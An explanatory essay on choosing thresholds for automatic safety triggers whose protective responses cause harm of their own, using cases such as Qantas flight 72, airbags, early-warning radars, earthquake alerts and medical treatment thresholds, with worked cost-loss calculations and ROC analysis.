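# Setting safety-trigger thresholds when the protective response itself causes harm

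## Triggers, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A safety trigger is a rule that starts a protective response when a measurement crosses a threshold. Airbags inflate when a car loses speed abruptly enough, chemical plants shut down when the pressure in a vessel passes a limit, exchanges halt trading when prices fall by a set percentage, and some AI systems withhold an answer when a second program rates it as too likely to be harmful. Lowering the threshold makes the system act more often without need. Many protective responses injure people or cost them money, so a lower threshold is not always safer. If unnecessary responses did no harm, the threshold could be set very low.

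Qantas flight 72 is a clear case of a false trigger causing harm. On 7 October 2008 the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth, in no danger of stalling, when its flight control computers pushed the nose down. A wing loses lift when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, is too high, so the A330 has an automatic defence against this. One of the three units that supply the computers with flight data had begun sending brief false readings. Some of these indicated a high angle of attack and set off the defence, as Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* recounts. The nose-down command lasted less than two seconds. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), it threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and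 nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously.

Any trigger has a score, a threshold and a response. On flight 72, the score was the measured angle of attack, the threshold was the angle that counted as too steep, and the response was the push on the nose. The fault was in the score, since the response would have been right if the readings had been true. The computers filtered bad readings by holding an earlier value for 1.2 seconds whenever a sensor suddenly disagreed with the others, but this filter could not handle false spikes 1.2 seconds apart. ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours in which this weakness had pitched an aircraft down. The design was good by most standards, but it still hurt more than a hundred people because a trigger responds to its score, whether or not the danger is real.

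### Four outcomes

There are four possible outcomes, because danger is either present or absent and the response either starts or does not. In a correct activation, the response starts and there is a danger for it to avert. In a false alarm, the response starts but there was no danger it could have averted. In a miss, there is a real danger but the response does not start. In a correct silence, there is no danger and the response does not start.

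A protective response does harm whenever it starts, so it is a mistake to count that harm only for false alarms. A plant that shuts down because of a real leak may lose as much production as one that shuts down because of a broken gauge, although the first shutdown also protects against the leak.

An airbag has to fill before the occupant has moved far, so its surface comes out at around 150 mph, according to the traffic-safety site Science Serving Society. Someone sitting too close is hit at that speed instead of striking the car's interior at perhaps 10 mph. By November 1996 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had identified 31 crashes in which a passenger airbag killed a child. It estimated that airbags had by then saved 1,664 people, of whom 1,500 were drivers. That leaves 164 passengers saved, about five for each crash in which a passenger airbag killed a child.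 NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2008) reports 284 confirmed deaths from frontal airbags up to the start of that year, 180 of them children.

Counting errors requires first specifying what danger the response is meant to avert, and for whom. In the air bag deaths, the sensors correctly measured real crashes. But *Front Air Bag Nondeployments in Frontal Crashes*, a study of bags that failed to inflate, describes the deaths and serious injuries as occurring in low-speed crashes that would not otherwise have caused major injury. If the bag had no serious harm to prevent, its activation was a false alarm. Relias Media's *Airbags and Crash Injury*, a guide for emergency physicians, gives the threshold as a change in speed of 10 to 12 mph. (NHTSA classes anything under 19 mph as a minor crash, as Kindelberger explains in describing its airbag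 investigations.) At 10 to 12 mph, a lap and shoulder belt is usually protection enough, but the bag may still keep an unbelted person's head from hitting the steering wheel. The same crash can therefore produce a false alarm for a belted occupant and a correct activation for an unbelted one.

Manufacturers later made airbags inflate with less force. This cut the number of children killed, apparently without weakening the protection of adults. Making the response less harmful is sometimes a better remedy than moving the threshold.

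### Alarms and triggers

An alarm informs a person, who then decides what to do, while a trigger acts by itself. Flight 72 had both. In the two minutes before the nose dropped, the crew received a stream of warnings and cautions, most of them spurious, which they could weigh against what else they knew about the aircraft. The aircraft then pitched down on an automatic command that the crew had no chance to review.

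An early automatic alarm shows how much depends on what happens after a signal crosses the threshold. In 1953 engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were building radars for the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of stations across Arctic Alaska and Canada meant to warn of Soviet bombers. Each station was to have a crew of only about ten, who would be busy with other work, and people are unreliable at watching for something that almost never happens. *Distant Early Warning Line Radars* (Naka and Ward, 2000), a first-hand account, describes the solution, a meter whose needle moved with the strength of the received signal. When the needle touched a second one set at the threshold, an electrical contact closed and a bell rang.

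The equipment made 1,728,000 such decisions a day, and the engineers wanted one false alarm a day, so the chance of a false alarm at each decision had to be about six in ten million. Ordinary air-defence radars of the period, which did much the same job, allowed one false alarm per turn of the antenna, or one every ten seconds, which comes to 8,640 a day. This was tolerable because operators were already watching the screen and could easily discard a false alarm once the next few turns showed that the blip was not an aircraft.

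With a trigger nobody discards them, and every crossing of the threshold brings the full response cost. A threshold that suits an alarm will for that reason often be too low for a trigger that uses the same score. Designers accept this because there may be no time to ask anyone. A side airbag typically has to deploy within the first 10 to 20 milliseconds of a crash, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. (Automatic braking is a harder case, since the driver may still have time to react.)

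### A worked example

Suppose a system assigns a score to every case. Scores for safe cases follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for dangerous cases follow a bell curve of the same shape, with a mean of 2. The base rate, or the proportion of cases that are dangerous, is 1 in 100.

The example is invented, and real scores are rarely so tidy, but a separation of 2 between the means is realistic, if a little high. In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, Scurich, John and Burns collect published separations for real tests, in the same units: 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying faces, 1.0 for tornado forecasts, 1.5 for forecasts of rain in Chicago and 2.0 for the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Most commonly used tests fall between 1 and 2, and values of 3 or more are rare.

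Now put the threshold at 1, halfway between the means. This is a convenient place to start and not a recommendation. A dangerous case escapes only if its score lies more than one standard deviation below the dangerous mean, which happens 16% of the time, so the trigger catches 84% of dangers. A safe case sets it off only if its score lies more than one standard deviation above the safe mean, which also happens 16% of the time. In 10,000 cases the expected counts are these:

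| | Danger present | Safe | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response starts | 84 | 1,571 | 1,655 |
| No response | 16 | 8,329 | 8,345 |
| All cases | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,655 activations, 84 are correct. That is about 5%.

The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases in which the response starts, here 1,571 out of 9,900, or 16%. The share of alarms that are false sounds similar but is much higher, at 1,571 out of 1,655, or 95%. A manufacturer who quotes 16% and an operator who complains that nineteen activations in twenty are pointless can both be right about the same machine, because one is dividing the false alarms by all safe cases and the other by all alarms.

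The gap comes from the base rate. Write p for the base rate, H for the hit rate (the share of dangerous cases in which the response starts) and F for the false-alarm rate. Then

share of activations that are correct = pH / (pH + (1 − p)F).

With H and F held at 84% and 16%, the share of activations that are correct is 84% if half of all cases are dangerous, 37% if one in ten is, 5% if one in a hundred is and about 0.5% if one in a thousand is. Only the base rate changes, not the detector. A trigger tested on equal numbers of dangerous and safe cases will therefore look far more trustworthy than it proves in service. At a base rate of one half, the false-alarm rate and the share of activations that are false alarms are both 16% in this example, which may be one reason people confuse them.

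The Distant Early Warning Line was an extreme case. The Soviet bombers it was built to detect never came, so it never gave a correct warning of an attack, and better radars could not have changed that.

The trigger is still useful even though only about 5% of its activations coincide with real danger. An activation raises the probability of danger from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 20, and the absence of one lowers it to about 1 in 500. Whether 1 in 20 is enough to justify the response depends on how much harm the response and the danger would each cause.

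The false-alarm rate depends on what the safe cases are like, not on the base rate, so the same machine can have different rates in different places. The Arctic engineers calculated their figure of one false alarm a day from electrical noise in the receiver. At a test site in Illinois, crews connected the radars to the same power source as the heating and ventilating compressors, and the bell rang so often when the compressors started up that the crews reported the radars as broken. Birds and bush pilots caused false alarms on a companion set of radars in the Arctic, and Naka and Ward report that the Air Force phased those radars out after a few years.

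### The ROC curve

Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. In the running example the choices include these:

| Threshold | Dangers caught | False-alarm rate | Activations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% | 2% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 18% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.1% | 54% |

Even at a threshold of 3, where the trigger misses five dangers out of six, nearly half of its activations are false.

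A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows a detector's false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the share of dangers it catches on the vertical axis, with a point for every possible threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the response never starts, to the top right, where it always does. If the detector's score contained no information about danger, the curve would be the straight diagonal between these corners, because the score would be as likely to cross the threshold in a safe case as in a dangerous one. Changing the threshold selects another point on the same curve, so it cannot reduce misses without also increasing false alarms.

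Reducing both kinds of error requires a better detector, which means a different curve. If the false-alarm rate stays at 16%, a detector catches 50% of dangers with a separation of 1 between the means, 84% with a separation of 2, and 98% with a separation of 3. With the threshold halfway between the means, Scurich and colleagues find that both error rates are about 30% at a separation of 1 and 15% at 2, and that getting them down to 1% takes a separation of more than 4.5, well beyond what ordinary tests achieve. Airbus made this kind of improvement after flight 72 by redesigning the algorithm that processes the angle-of-attack readings, so that the same pattern of false spikes would no longer be mistaken for a real danger.

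A single accuracy figure hides all of this. In the running example, a trigger that never fires is right in 99% of cases but protects nobody, while the trigger with its threshold at 1 is right in only 84%. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, used such limitations of accuracy to introduce the ROC curve to medical physicists.

The ROC curve comes from radar research of the early 1950s. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) considered an observer who receives a varying voltage and has to say whether it is noise alone or a signal plus noise. They graphed the probabilities of detection and false alarm at each threshold, which they called the "operating level". (Many accounts date the curve to the Second World War, but Huijzer.xyz's *The history of the ROC curve* (2024), which traces it through the original papers, found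 no evidence of wartime use and no mention by name before 1953.) They worked out mathematically how the observer should compute the score, but left the choice of operating level to the observer because it depends on how many false alarms are permissible, how probable a signal was to begin with, and which of the two errors matters more.

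## Calculating a threshold from costs

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox left the choice of operating level to the observer. But an observer who can put numbers on the harms needs only a few lines of algebra to find the threshold with the lowest expected harm.

### The rule

The probability that a case is dangerous, given its score, is q. (The base rate p is the probability before the score is known.) A danger costs L if the response does not start. The response averts a fraction e of that cost, so e is 1 if the response always works completely and 0 if it never helps. The response itself costs C1 in a real danger and C0 in a false alarm. These two costs can differ. For example, if a plant shuts down because of a real leak but would have lost the day's production anyway, C1 is smaller than C0.

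Without the response, the expected cost is qL. With the response, there is a probability q of a real danger, which costs C1 plus the damage that the response fails to avert, (1 − e)L. There is also a probability 1 − q of a false alarm, which costs C0. Altogether,

expected cost of responding = q[(1 − e)L + C1] + (1 − q)C0.

Responding is better when this is less than qL. Rearranging the terms gives

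q(eL − C1) > (1 − q)C0.

The left side is the net gain from responding to a real danger, multiplied by the chance that the danger is real. The right side is the cost of a false alarm, multiplied by the chance of one. If eL is no more than C1, the left side cannot be positive and the response should never start, even when the danger is certain, because it costs at least as much as it saves. Otherwise the response should start when

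q > C0 / (eL − C1 + C0).

If C0 is zero, so is this threshold. The threshold for q depends only on the costs, but the base rate affects how high a score has to be before q reaches it.

Doctors know the rule as the treatment threshold, which Pauker and Kassirer published in 1975. It is the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient when no further test is available. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines B as the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and H as the net harm of treating one who does not. (H here is not the hit rate.) The doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). This is the same formula in different notation, with B corresponding to eL − C1 and H to C0.

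Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, applies it to a patient who may have a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can break loose and kill. Anticoagulant drugs reduce that risk but can cause fatal bleeding. Habbema puts the short-term risk of death at 10% for an untreated patient with a clot and 2% for a treated one. For a patient without a clot, the risk is 1% with treatment and zero without. B is therefore 8 percentage points and H is 1, so the threshold is 1/9, or 11.1%. At that threshold eight patients in nine have no clot, and for each of them the drug is pure risk, but the ninth gains as much as the other eight lose. The 2% lumps together the clots that the drug fails to stop and the bleeding that it causes. Habbema has no need to separate them, because only the difference eL − C1 matters. (When the two risks are known separately, it is possible to ask how often a treatment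 must succeed to be worth giving, as *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* does.)

Weather forecasters use a simpler version called the cost-loss ratio. They assume that a precaution works completely, so e is 1, and that it costs the same amount C whether or not the bad weather comes. The threshold is then C/L. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014), a note for users of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, gives the example of a governor deciding whether to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. If evacuating costs a tenth of what the storm would otherwise destroy, the governor should order it once the probability of the storm passes 0.1. If the precaution averts only part of the loss, the threshold rises to C/(eL), and a user who still applies C/L will act too readily.

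### The running example with costs

In the running example, suppose L is 100, the response averts 80% of that, and it costs 10 whenever it starts, so C0 and C1 are both 10. The units do not matter, because multiplying every cost by the same number does not change the threshold. The formula gives 10/(80 − 10 + 10) = 0.125, so the response should start when the chance of danger is at least one in eight.

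Comparing the heights of the two bell curves converts the probability threshold of 0.125 into a score threshold. At a score of x, the curve for dangerous cases is exp(2x − 2) times as high as the curve for safe ones. With a base rate of 1 in 100, the odds of danger start at 1 to 99, and the score multiplies them by this ratio. A probability of 0.125 means odds of 1 to 7, so exp(2x − 2) has to equal 99/7, or about 14.1, which gives a score threshold of about 2.32. At that threshold, the false-alarm rate is 1% and the miss rate is 63%.

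The table compares this threshold with others. Its last column shows the avoidable cost, which is the total cost minus what would remain if the response started in every dangerous case and in no safe one. Each miss adds 70 (the 80 that the response would have averted minus the 10 it would have cost), and each false alarm adds 10.

| Score threshold | Probability of danger at that score | Misses per 10,000 cases | False alarms per 10,000 cases | Avoidable cost per case |
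|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2 | 4,950 | 4.97 |
| 1 | 1% | 16 | 1,571 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 7% | 50 | 225 | 0.58 |
| 2.32 | 12.5% | 63 | 99 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 36% | 84 | 13 | 0.60 |
| Never respond | | 100 | 0 | 0.70 |

The threshold of 1, halfway between the means, is more than twice as costly as switching the trigger off. A case that scores exactly 1 is no more likely to be dangerous than an unmeasured case, so responding to it is not justified at these costs.

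The best threshold reduces the avoidable cost only from 0.70 to 0.54. Palmer and Richardson describe a scale on which a perfect forecast has a value of 1 and the better of always acting and never acting has a value of 0. The trigger's value on that scale is 0.23, although its detector is better than most that Scurich and colleagues surveyed.

A threshold of 2.32 misses 63% of dangers, but lowering it would do more harm than good as long as the detector, the costs and the base rate stay the same. A typical dangerous case scores 2. For every dangerous case with that score there are about 13 safe ones, and the score can't distinguish them. Responding to all of them would cause about 130 units of harm from false alarms for every 70 units of benefit. Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch 13 more dangers in 10,000 cases, a benefit of about 890 units, but the 126 extra false alarms would cause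 about 1,260 units of harm.

Changing any of these inputs can change the answer a great deal. If the response cost 1 instead of 10, the probability threshold would fall to 0.0125, the score threshold would fall to about 1.1, and the trigger would catch 81% of dangers. This is the benefit of making a response gentler, as the airbag manufacturers did. If the response still cost 10 and danger were ten times as common, the probability threshold would stay at 0.125, but the score threshold would again be about 1.1 and the trigger would again catch 81%. With the original costs and base rate, a detector whose means were 3 apart would catch 73%, with slightly fewer false alarms than the original detector.

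The figure of one in eight describes the weakest case that justifies a response, not the average activation. At the best threshold, 27% of activations are correct. An operator who applied the figure to the average might lower the threshold until only one activation in eight was correct. This would eliminate the trigger's entire benefit, because seven false alarms at 10 each cancel the 70 gained from one correct activation.

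Real forecasters have made an error much like putting the threshold at 1. Keith and Mason, in *The Value in Probabilities for Aerodrome Forecasts*, studied forecasts of whether visibility and cloud at Melbourne and other Australian airports would fall below the minimum that airlines use to decide how much fuel to carry. Their base rate of 2% and separation of 2.1 are close to those in the running example. For a flight from Singapore to Melbourne, Qantas put the cost of a false alarm at $1,390 and the cost of a miss, net of what a correct forecast would have cost, at $10,535. The best threshold is therefore a probability of 1,390/(1,390 + 10,535), or 0.117. In practice, the Melbourne forecasters predicted bad weather once they thought it about 2% likely, which Keith and Mason attributed to how the forecasters saw the consequences of a miss.

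At that threshold the errors cost an average of $231 per flight, against $128 at the best one. Never predicting bad weather would have cost 2% of $10,535, or $211, so for this flight the forecasts were slightly worse than none. The forecasters were too cautious for this flight but not cautious enough for a short flight from Sydney to Melbourne, where the best threshold was 0.008, well below the one they were using. No single yes-or-no forecast could suit both flights, so Keith and Mason wanted forecasters to publish the probability and let each airline apply its own threshold. Palmer and Richardson make a similar point with forecasts of rain over Europe in the summer of 2014. Users with very high or very low cost-loss ratios would have done better to ignore a single best-guess forecast, while probability forecasts were useful to a much wider range of people.

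### Earthquake warnings

An earthquake warning system detects the first, weaker waves near the source, estimates the earthquake's location and size, and sends an alert that can arrive before the strong shaking. Only seconds are available, so no official can review the alert. Lifts, trains and factories can respond to it automatically.

In *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy*, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) asked how well a warning system could do if it knew an earthquake's location and final size the moment it began. Even then it would make errors, because the shaking at a given site typically differs from the predicted value by a factor of about two. There are too few recordings of strong shaking to measure the error rates reliably, so they simulated earthquakes. One catalogue contained more than 40 million California earthquakes over 480,000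 simulated years, with shaking calculated for San Francisco, Los Angeles, Sacramento and Bakersfield. Another contained 10 million earthquakes at random locations. For each earthquake, they calculated the expected shaking, drew an "actual" value at random from the spread around it, and checked whether an alert would have been right. The proportions of correct, false and missed alerts were similar in all the catalogues.

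Suppose a user suffers damage when the ground accelerates at more than 20% of gravity. One policy is to alert this user whenever the expected shaking exceeds 20%, which is the same as acting when the probability of damage exceeds 0.5. With the randomly located earthquakes, this policy misses 72% of the damaging ones because small earthquakes are so common. Each step down in magnitude brings about ten times as many earthquakes but only halves the shaking. Only 0.051% of the simulated earthquakes were expected to exceed the damage level. A tiny share of the rest shook the ground much harder than expected, but the rest were so numerous that this share made up most of the damaging earthquakes.

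To find a better policy, Minson and colleagues compare the user's costs with and without alerts. Let r be the cost of the damage that an alert could prevent, divided by the cost of acting on the alert. Let f be the number of false alerts for each correct one, and m the number of missed earthquakes for each correct alert. (They call f the false alert rate, but it is not the false-alarm rate.) The share of preventable losses that the user saves is then

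CR = (1 − (1 + f)/r) / (1 + m).

The saving can also be written as the share of damaging earthquakes caught, multiplied by 1 − 1/(r × the share of alerts that are correct). For example, if r is 5 and one alert in five is correct, the saving is zero however many earthquakes the system catches.

Their example of a user with r = 5 is a printer whose presses jam in strong shaking, causing $1,000 of damage. Shutting the presses down in time prevents the jam but costs $200 in lost work. Even with perfect alerts, the printer would pay $200 for every damaging earthquake, so alerts can save at most 80% of the damage cost. A user with r = 100 is at the other extreme, because acting costs only 1% as much as the damage. The table shows what each user would save if damage began when shaking reached 20% of gravity. Some entries are calculated from the formula.

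| Act when the probability of damage exceeds | Damaging earthquakes caught | Alerts that are false | Saving with r = 5 | Saving with r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 31% | 20% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 70% | 24% | 71% |
| 0.05 | 84% | 79% | 4% | 80% |

The user with r = 100 saves 28% of losses by acting at a probability of 0.5 and 80% by acting at 0.05, even though 79% of alerts at the lower threshold are false. The printer would lose almost all of the benefit by acting at 0.05. Both results are consistent with setting the threshold at the cost-loss ratio, which here is 1/r. *How to use early warning information*, a thesis chapter from the California Institute of Technology, derives the same threshold for earthquake alerts. The threshold is 0.2 for the printer and 0.01 for the user with r = 100, who should therefore act at even lower probabilities than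 the one in the last row of the table.

Minson and colleagues doubt that earthquake alerts are a good way to protect nuclear plants, because an emergency reactor shutdown costs more than $250 million, not counting the damage to the reactor's working life. The thesis chapter likewise suggests that r is far above 1 for stopping a lift at the nearest floor but perhaps not much above 1 for shutting down a nuclear plant. The same forecast might therefore justify stopping every lift in a city but not shutting down its reactor.

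Minson and colleagues expect that even users with a fairly low r will do best to act when the forecast shaking is well below the level that causes damage. This does not hold for a user with r = 1.5, whose threshold is a probability of two thirds. As the thesis chapter points out, that user should sometimes do nothing even when the expected shaking is above the damage level. The disagreement matters little in practice, because a user with r = 1.5 who acted at a probability of 0.5 would save only about 1% of losses.

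Evidence from real earthquakes, as well as simulations, supports low thresholds. *How low should we alert?* (2022) uses historical earthquakes and also finds that the alerted area is too small if the system alerts only where the target level of shaking is expected. However, real systems cannot measure an earthquake's final size at the start. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replays the earthquakes of February 2023 in Türkiye through a working algorithm, which at first put one of them in the wrong place and tended to underestimate the largest. With low alert thresholds, the algorithm still provided up to 20 to 30 seconds of warning in some places with damaging shaking.

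The cost of an alert to the public is less certain. Minson and colleagues treat dropping to the floor and taking cover as essentially free. Cochran, one of those colleagues, is more guarded in a later article with Husker, *How low should we go when warning for earthquakes?* (2019), where they write that knowledge of how people respond to alerts often rests on anecdotes. *The urgency-necessity earthquake alert trade-off* uses records of people hurt indirectly during missile attacks in Israel, for example while responding to the alarm, to make a rough estimate of how many people unnecessary earthquake alerts would hurt. It finds that the cost of these injuries would be much lower than that of injuries from waiting for a more certain alert. That supports a low threshold for the public, at least while people still heed the warnings.

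### Where the rule can go wrong

The rule compares responding with doing nothing, but often there is a third choice, to find out more first. Habbema's doctor could order venography, an X-ray of the veins that settles whether there is a clot but itself kills 0.2% of patients. Compared with doing nothing, the test saves 8% of the patients who have a clot, so it is worth the risk when 8% × q exceeds 0.2%, where q is the probability of a clot. That is true when q is above 2.5%. Compared with treating at once, the test spares patients without a clot a 1% risk of fatal bleeding, so it is worth the risk when 1% × (1 − q) exceeds 0.2%, which is true when q is below 80%. Between 2.5% and 80% the doctor should test, and the old threshold of 11.1% no longer applies. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) calls the lower limit the testing threshold and the upper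 one the test-treatment threshold. For an automatic trigger, the third choice might be to take a second reading or ask an operator, if there is time.

A subtler mistake is to count the same probability twice. "Danger" can mean a condition that might lead to harm, such as a gas leak, or the harm itself, such as an explosion. Suppose one leak in ten explodes and an explosion costs 1,000. The average leak then costs 100, as in the running example, and the response should start at a leak probability of 0.125. Now suppose an engineer replaces the leak detector with one that estimates the probability of an explosion, but keeps L at 100. The one-in-ten chance that a leak explodes is now counted twice, once in the detector's estimate and once in L. The correct L is 1,000, which lowers the threshold from 0.125 to 0.0125.

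Djulbegovic and colleagues argue that medicine often makes this mistake. Their example is a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban in patients who had already had months of treatment for a clot. Another clot formed in 7.1% of the patients on placebo and 1.3% of those on the drug, a reduction of 81%. They put the risk of major bleeding from the drug at 4.8% and at first count a bleed as exactly as bad as a clot. Putting 4.8% for C, 81% for e and 7.1% for L into C/(eL) gives a threshold of 83%. That threshold can't be applied to the probability of another clot, because the 7.1% is already that probability. Applying it that way would mean hardly anyone should take the drug. These patients certainly have a tendency to form clots, but how likely they are to form another is uncertain. The drug is worth taking when 81% of that probability exceeds 4.8%, so the threshold is 5.9%, and the average patient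 in the trial was above it.

Both figures come from the same inequality, solved for different quantities, although Djulbegovic and colleagues present the 5.9% as the result of a second threshold model. The objection does not count against the rule, but it is a good reason to define the danger before estimating anything.

The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that one in eight of the cases given a 12.5% probability is dangerous. Small calibration errors do little harm because costs change slowly near the best threshold. Keith and Mason's forecasters tended to overstate the chance of bad weather, so acting at a forecast probability of 11.7% would have meant acting at a true probability of about 7%. This would have raised the cost of errors from $128 to $135 per flight. In the running example, acting at 7% or 36% instead of 12.5% adds about a tenth to the avoidable cost.

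Large failures are another matter, and a wrong base rate easily produces one. Suppose that engineers tune the running example's trigger at a site where one case in ten is dangerous, then install it where the figure is one in a hundred. The trigger will respond to cases that it rates at 12.5% but that are really dangerous about 1.3% of the time. The avoidable cost comes to 1.42 per case, twice that of having no trigger. One way round the problem is to skip the probabilities and pick whichever threshold would have cost least in past cases. *Decision-Making from Probability Forecasts using Calculations of Forecast Value* describes a method of this kind for weather forecasts, which removes the need for calibration. (It would not have helped these engineers, whose past cases came from the wrong site.)

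Finally, all the harms have to be on one scale. Habbema does this by counting only short-term deaths. Palmer and Richardson accept that the loss in a disaster includes human suffering, but they still have to assume that this loss has a numerical value. Wu, Beck and Heaton make the conversion unusually explicit in *Decision criteria for Earthquake Early Warning applications*. They consider an alarm to evacuate a four-storey building in Los Angeles. They expect a collapse to kill 20 people, and they count the business lost in an evacuation as equivalent to 0.2 of a life. On these figures, the alarm should sound when the probability of collapse exceeds 0.006. They chose 0.2 as a reasonably low value, and a higher one would have raised the threshold.

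In the rivaroxaban example the two harms are more alike, but patients still disagree about how bad one is relative to the other. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite research in which most patients regard a major bleed as about three quarters as bad as a clot. Using that weight lowers the threshold from 5.9% to 4.4%. Some patients would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, and for them the drug is worth taking once the chance of another clot passes 0.3%.

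## Choosing when costs or probabilities are disputed

Patients who disagree about how bad a bleed is can each use their own threshold, but a screening programme or a chemical plant usually has to choose one, even if the people it affects disagree about the costs, the base rate or both. Several methods can still produce a threshold, each by replacing some of the information the cost formula requires with its own assumption.

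### Reading a threshold backwards

The cost formula turns costs into a threshold, but it also works in reverse. Let the price ratio R be the number of false alarms that would together be as bad as one miss. In the earlier notation it is (eL − C1)/C0, which is 7 in the running example. If a trigger responds once the probability of danger passes q, the price ratio that would justify it is

R = (1 − q)/q.

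*Extensions to decision curve analysis* explains that a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not at a lower risk, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The Melbourne forecasters whom Keith and Mason studied predicted bad weather once its probability reached about 2%, which implies that they treated a missed event as 49 times as bad as a false alarm. Qantas's figures for the Singapore flight imply a ratio of 7.6. The forecasters may never have considered their ratio, but stating it allows an airline to dispute it.

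Inferring a price ratio from a score threshold also requires the base rate. In the running example, a threshold of 1 implies a price ratio of 99 if one case in a hundred is dangerous, but only 9 if one in ten is. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) applies a price ratio of 400 for tuberculosis, which a 1971 study derived from a physician's views on the value of right and wrong diagnoses, to a test with a separation of 1. At the American base rate it uses, 0.05%, the best threshold catches about one case in seven, with a false-alarm rate below 2%. At the 0.87% base rate in Lusaka province, Zambia, the best threshold catches 96% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 78%. Someone who compared only the thresholds might conclude that Zambian doctors cared far more about missing tuberculosis, although the price ratio is the same in both places.

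Kaivanto and Steel also work out what values would justify the scientific convention of 5% significance. Under this convention, researchers announce an effect only if chance alone would produce such strong evidence at most 5% of the time. With a separation of 2, this is the best threshold only when the odds against a real effect, divided by the ratio of a miss's harm to a false alarm's, equal 3.63. If half of the effects that researchers test are real, a false alarm must be 3.63 times as bad as a miss. If one in a hundred is real, a miss must be about 27 times as bad as a false alarm. Kaivanto and Steel do not attribute these values to the scientists who use the convention.

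*Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (van der Waal, Abbey and colleagues, 2026) estimates the trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms in Dutch breast screening. In 2019, 21 radiologists scored each mammogram for suspicion during their normal work, and the researchers later checked which women had developed cancer within two years. Individual radiologists recommended recalling 2.26% of women for further tests. Raising this rate by one percentage point would find an estimated 0.29 more cancers per 1,000 examinations, or one for about every 33 extra false alarms. Lowering it by one point would miss an estimated 0.65 more cancers per 1,000, or one for about every 14 false alarms avoided. The present threshold therefore suits someone who would accept 14 false alarms to find one more cancer, but not 33.

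Van der Waal and colleagues conclude that this threshold seems to optimise the trade-off, because the curve of cancers found against women recalled levels off near it. But the bend in a curve does not settle the price. Someone who would accept 50 false alarms to find a cancer should still want a lower threshold. (Nor do recall rates alone reveal the price. Two American studies put the best rate at 7–9% and 12–14%, but American screening differs in many other ways.)

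### Fixing a false-alarm budget

Another approach is to set a ceiling on the false-alarm rate and catch as many dangers as possible within it. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out how to do this in 1933. Their rule divides the probability of an observation in a dangerous case by its probability in a safe one, and triggers the response when the result exceeds a constant k. The value of k is the one that makes the false-alarm rate equal the ceiling. No other rule with the same false-alarm rate catches more dangers.

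In the running example, the likelihood ratio rises with the score, so the Neyman-Pearson rule reduces to a single score threshold. A 1% false-alarm budget sets the threshold at 2.33 and catches 37% of dangers, while a 5% budget sets it at 1.64 and catches 64%. Neither calculation uses a cost or a base rate. The 1% budget happens to give almost exactly the threshold that minimizes cost, but the 5% budget has an avoidable cost of 0.75 per case, slightly more than the 0.70 of never responding. The rule catches as many dangers as possible within either budget, but it gives no reason to prefer one budget over the other.

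When costs or probabilities are disputed, the threshold has to come from another source. *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch* (Kaivanto and Kwon, 2015) recounts that Neyman and Pearson wrote that the balance between false positives and false negatives "must be left to the investigator". Most investigators adopted a 5% significance level, which Ronald Fisher had recommended in 1925 as a convenient limit. It became entrenched through habit and because Fisher's printed tables, to save space, gave results for only a few levels.

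The Dutch breast cancer screening programme used to recall about 1% of women, until a simulation published in 2005 suggested that recalling more would find many more cancers, with the benefit levelling off as recalls rose further. The programme therefore adopted a target of 2%, which is now a ceiling of 2.5% on all recalls, including correct ones. *Evaluation of reader performance during interpretation of breast cancer screening* reports that by 2011, with recalls close to the target, the programme was finding 40% more cancers than the simulation had predicted. The simulation was useful for predicting how detection would change with the recall rate, but it was a poor guide to how many cancers would be found.

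Sometimes the number of alarms that people have time to investigate limits how low thresholds can be. Fricker (2008), in *Optimizing a System of Threshold-based Sensors with Application to Biosurveillance*, considers a system that watches health data from the 200 largest American cities for signs of a biological attack. The system is allowed one false signal a day nationwide. If every city has the same threshold, it detects 28% of attacks that raise the local reading by two standard deviations. Fricker assumes that a city's probability of attack is proportional to its population, and gives likelier targets lower thresholds, which raises detection to 39% with no more false signals. Doubling a city's probability of attack lowers its threshold by about 0.35 standard deviations. The calculation requires an estimate of how likely each city is to be the target if an attack happens, but not of how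 likely an attack is.

*Optimizing Systems of Threshold Detection Sensors* (Banschbach, 2008) extends the model to all 3,141 American counties. With the budget unchanged, the best thresholds leave well over a thousand small counties with practically no chance of detecting an attack. Adding sensors without allowing more false alarms makes the whole system less likely to detect an attack.

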